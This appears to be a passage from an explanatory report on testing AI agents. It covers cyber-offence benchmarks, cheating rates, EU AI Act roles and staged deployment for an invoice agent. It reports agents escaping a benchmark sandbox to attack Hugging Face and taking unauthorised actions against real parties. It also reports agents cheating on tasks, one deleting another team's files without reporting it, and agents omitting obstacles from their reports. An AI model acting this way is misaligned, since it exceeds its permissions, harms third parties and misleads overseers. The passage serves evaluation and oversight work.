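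System cards and related safety reports often put results for models and agents side by side, so readers have to check what ran in each test. The results below come from OpenAI, from Anthropic, and from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the outside security firm Irregular.

| Result | What ran | Whose harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak requests for hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | The model, scored on its refusals | The score describes the model's own safeguards, not the filters around it |
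| GPT-6 Astra on computer tasks that provoke misbehaviour | An agent | OpenAI's generic harness, with a separate result for its products' default protections |
| GPT-6.2 Astra failing to mention obstacles (November 2026) | An agent | OpenAI's, with fewer omissions once Codex's instructions were added |
| Hidden instructions against Claude Opus 4.6 | An agent | Anthropic's, with very different results for coding and for operating a screen |
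| GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of "easy" hacking challenges on real systems, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol | An agent | Irregular's |

None of these describes the packaging company's harness, but the second and third are the most useful to the company because they show how much the provider's own additions matter. Irregular also reports that Astra solved 20 of 22 smaller challenges "at least once", a figure that depends on how many tries it had.

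### Zero Energy: a result and its conditions

*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network built to test hacking agents. Experts spent five months building and hardening the network and did not deliberately plant a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

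The conditions affect what we can conclude:

- The Institute switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. This makes sense when measuring what a model can do, but someone using the public version would face refusals and monitoring.
- Nobody was defending the network. A real security team might have noticed the attack and cut it off.
- A setup error gave the model a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The result therefore doesn't show that it could have broken in without that help.
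- The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The Institute puts the median cost at $168, which is a better guide to a typical attack.
- Twelve successes out of twelve don't prove a success rate of 100%. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of doing this well.

The result is still important. All three models faced the same network, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the newer models are clearly much better at this test. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now.

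Reports can also show partial progress. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview finished an earlier 32-step network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The institute plotted progress against the number of tokens used, up to 100 million. In a separate study, listed in *Updates on AISI's work*, it found that raising the limit on computation changed both the measured ability of agents and how fast that ability seemed to be improving.

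Tests like these can cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking benchmark escaped from their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Institute has disclosed that agents in one of its own routine tests took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A test plan therefore also has to cover containment. The packaging company's test copy should use an imitation bank and have no working password for the real one.

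### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, with rates ranging from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and didn't report it, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026).

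Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, almost the same as the 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. A company whose work resembled that scenario would see cheating much more than 4% of the time. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so customers can look for the ones closest to their own use. It keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data, but this makes it harder for outsiders to judge how realistic they are.

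The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance. Small differences near the top of the ranking are less meaningful, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The ranking also depends on which hazard is tested. Google's newest models cheated more than OpenAI's but were among the best at resisting hidden instructions.

A low rate of bad behaviour in one set of scenarios doesn't guarantee good behaviour in another. In September, the AI Security Institute found that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The institute tested an earlier version than the one with the 0.8% rate, so the two results don't conflict, but one can't be used in place of the other.

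### Models and systems in EU law

The EU's AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of tasks, but it becomes an AI system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The model behind an API is a general-purpose AI model, and the invoice agent is an AI system.

The EU AI Act's duties for model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers must give companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, run adversarial tests and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

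The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter calls for testing models with harnesses and tools like those expected in real use, and thoroughly enough not to underestimate what a model can do. It also calls for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. The Code therefore includes some agent testing, even though it applies to models. But it focuses on very large dangers, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, so it gives providers little reason to test whether an agent makes mistaken payments.

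A customer that builds the harness usually becomes responsible for the system. Under the Act, a system's provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into use under its own name. This includes systems built for one's own use. If the packaging company builds the invoice agent itself, it is both the system's provider and its user. If a consultancy sells the company a finished agent under the consultancy's name, the consultancy is the provider. Writing a harness doesn't make the company the provider of the model, because it hasn't changed the model's weights.

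These roles bring demanding test requirements only if the system is "high-risk". Paying invoices isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but sorting job applications is. If the company let the same agent rank applicants who email their CVs, the agent would need risk management, testing, logs and human oversight, and a new assessment after any substantial change. The Act originally applied most of these rules from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

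A simpler duty probably does apply to the invoice agent. Since August 2026, systems that deal directly with people must be designed to tell them they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It may not be obvious to a supplier's employee who gets an email from the agent. In Staufer and colleagues' Index, 21 of the 30 agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI.

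The Act therefore doesn't require a full test of an ordinary invoice agent. The company's main reason to run such a test is the risk of losing money, and contracts and national law will largely determine whether it can recover any losses.

### Guidance elsewhere

American rules also focus mainly on models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report on new frontier models. In August, the White House announced a framework for evaluating the abilities of advanced AI but decided not to publish it, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #79*. Companies outside the process therefore can't use it to design their own tests.

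NIST began an initiative on standards for agents in February 2026. It has also called for shared methods of finding and preventing cheating in agent tests, and warned that the problem may grow as models improve. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, is closer to what the packaging company needs. The voluntary framework advises organisations to limit what an agent can access, decide where a person must approve its actions, test it before use and keep monitoring it during use.

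### Too many harnesses to test

Model providers can reasonably object that they can't test every harness. If each tool has three permission settings, an agent with three tools has 27 possible combinations, and one with twelve has 531,441. Customers also write their own instructions, and their agents build up different notes.

Providers can still test a few representative configurations, such as a simple harness, their own product with its default settings, and the strongest harness they can build. Gringras's results suggest adding a harness that splits up tasks. Companies that sell agent platforms could test their default settings for all their customers, and they should also test common departures from those settings. HubSpot's agent builder, for example, requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it.

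Limits on permissions can work even in harnesses that nobody has tested. For example, a company can check that its payment tool pays only accounts on file, as it would check any other program, and the limit then holds for any model and instructions. The limit fails if the agent can change the accounts on file or reach the bank another way. It also doesn't prevent harm through permitted actions, such as sending an email that reveals a confidential price.

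The company can also release the agent in stages. It might start by letting the agent draft emails and propose payments, then let it make payments of up to €500 without approval. Jackson and Khan point out that an agent that drafts emails for review poses very different risks from one that sends them, even if both get the same score on a fixed benchmark. Suppose 800 emails pass in the first stage without an error. The error rate is then probably below 3/800, or about 0.4%, by the formula above. Even if every error cost the full €500, the expected loss in the next stage would probably be below €1,500 a month. This assumes that the agent behaves the same way once it can pay, which the company has to test in the second stage.

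OpenAI also staged access to its hacking-capable models in August 2026. It couldn't rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability, so it delayed its release and tested the safeguards further. Meanwhile, it gave vetted security teams a less restricted version of an older model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

Tests before release will miss some failures, so the company has to keep testing and monitoring. Jackson and Khan recommend running automatic tests every night to catch the effects of a changed prompt, model or tool. They also warn against fixing an agent by looking at the tests it failed, because it may then pass those tests without getting better at anything else. The company could therefore set aside some test emails and not use them when fixing the agent. It can also turn real incidents into new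 tests, as OpenAI did for its long-running model.

Monitoring helps only if someone can act on the results. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four others could run on their own but had no documented way to stop them. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop every agent at once, so a company that needed to stop a faulty invoice agent would also have to shut down its customer service agent.
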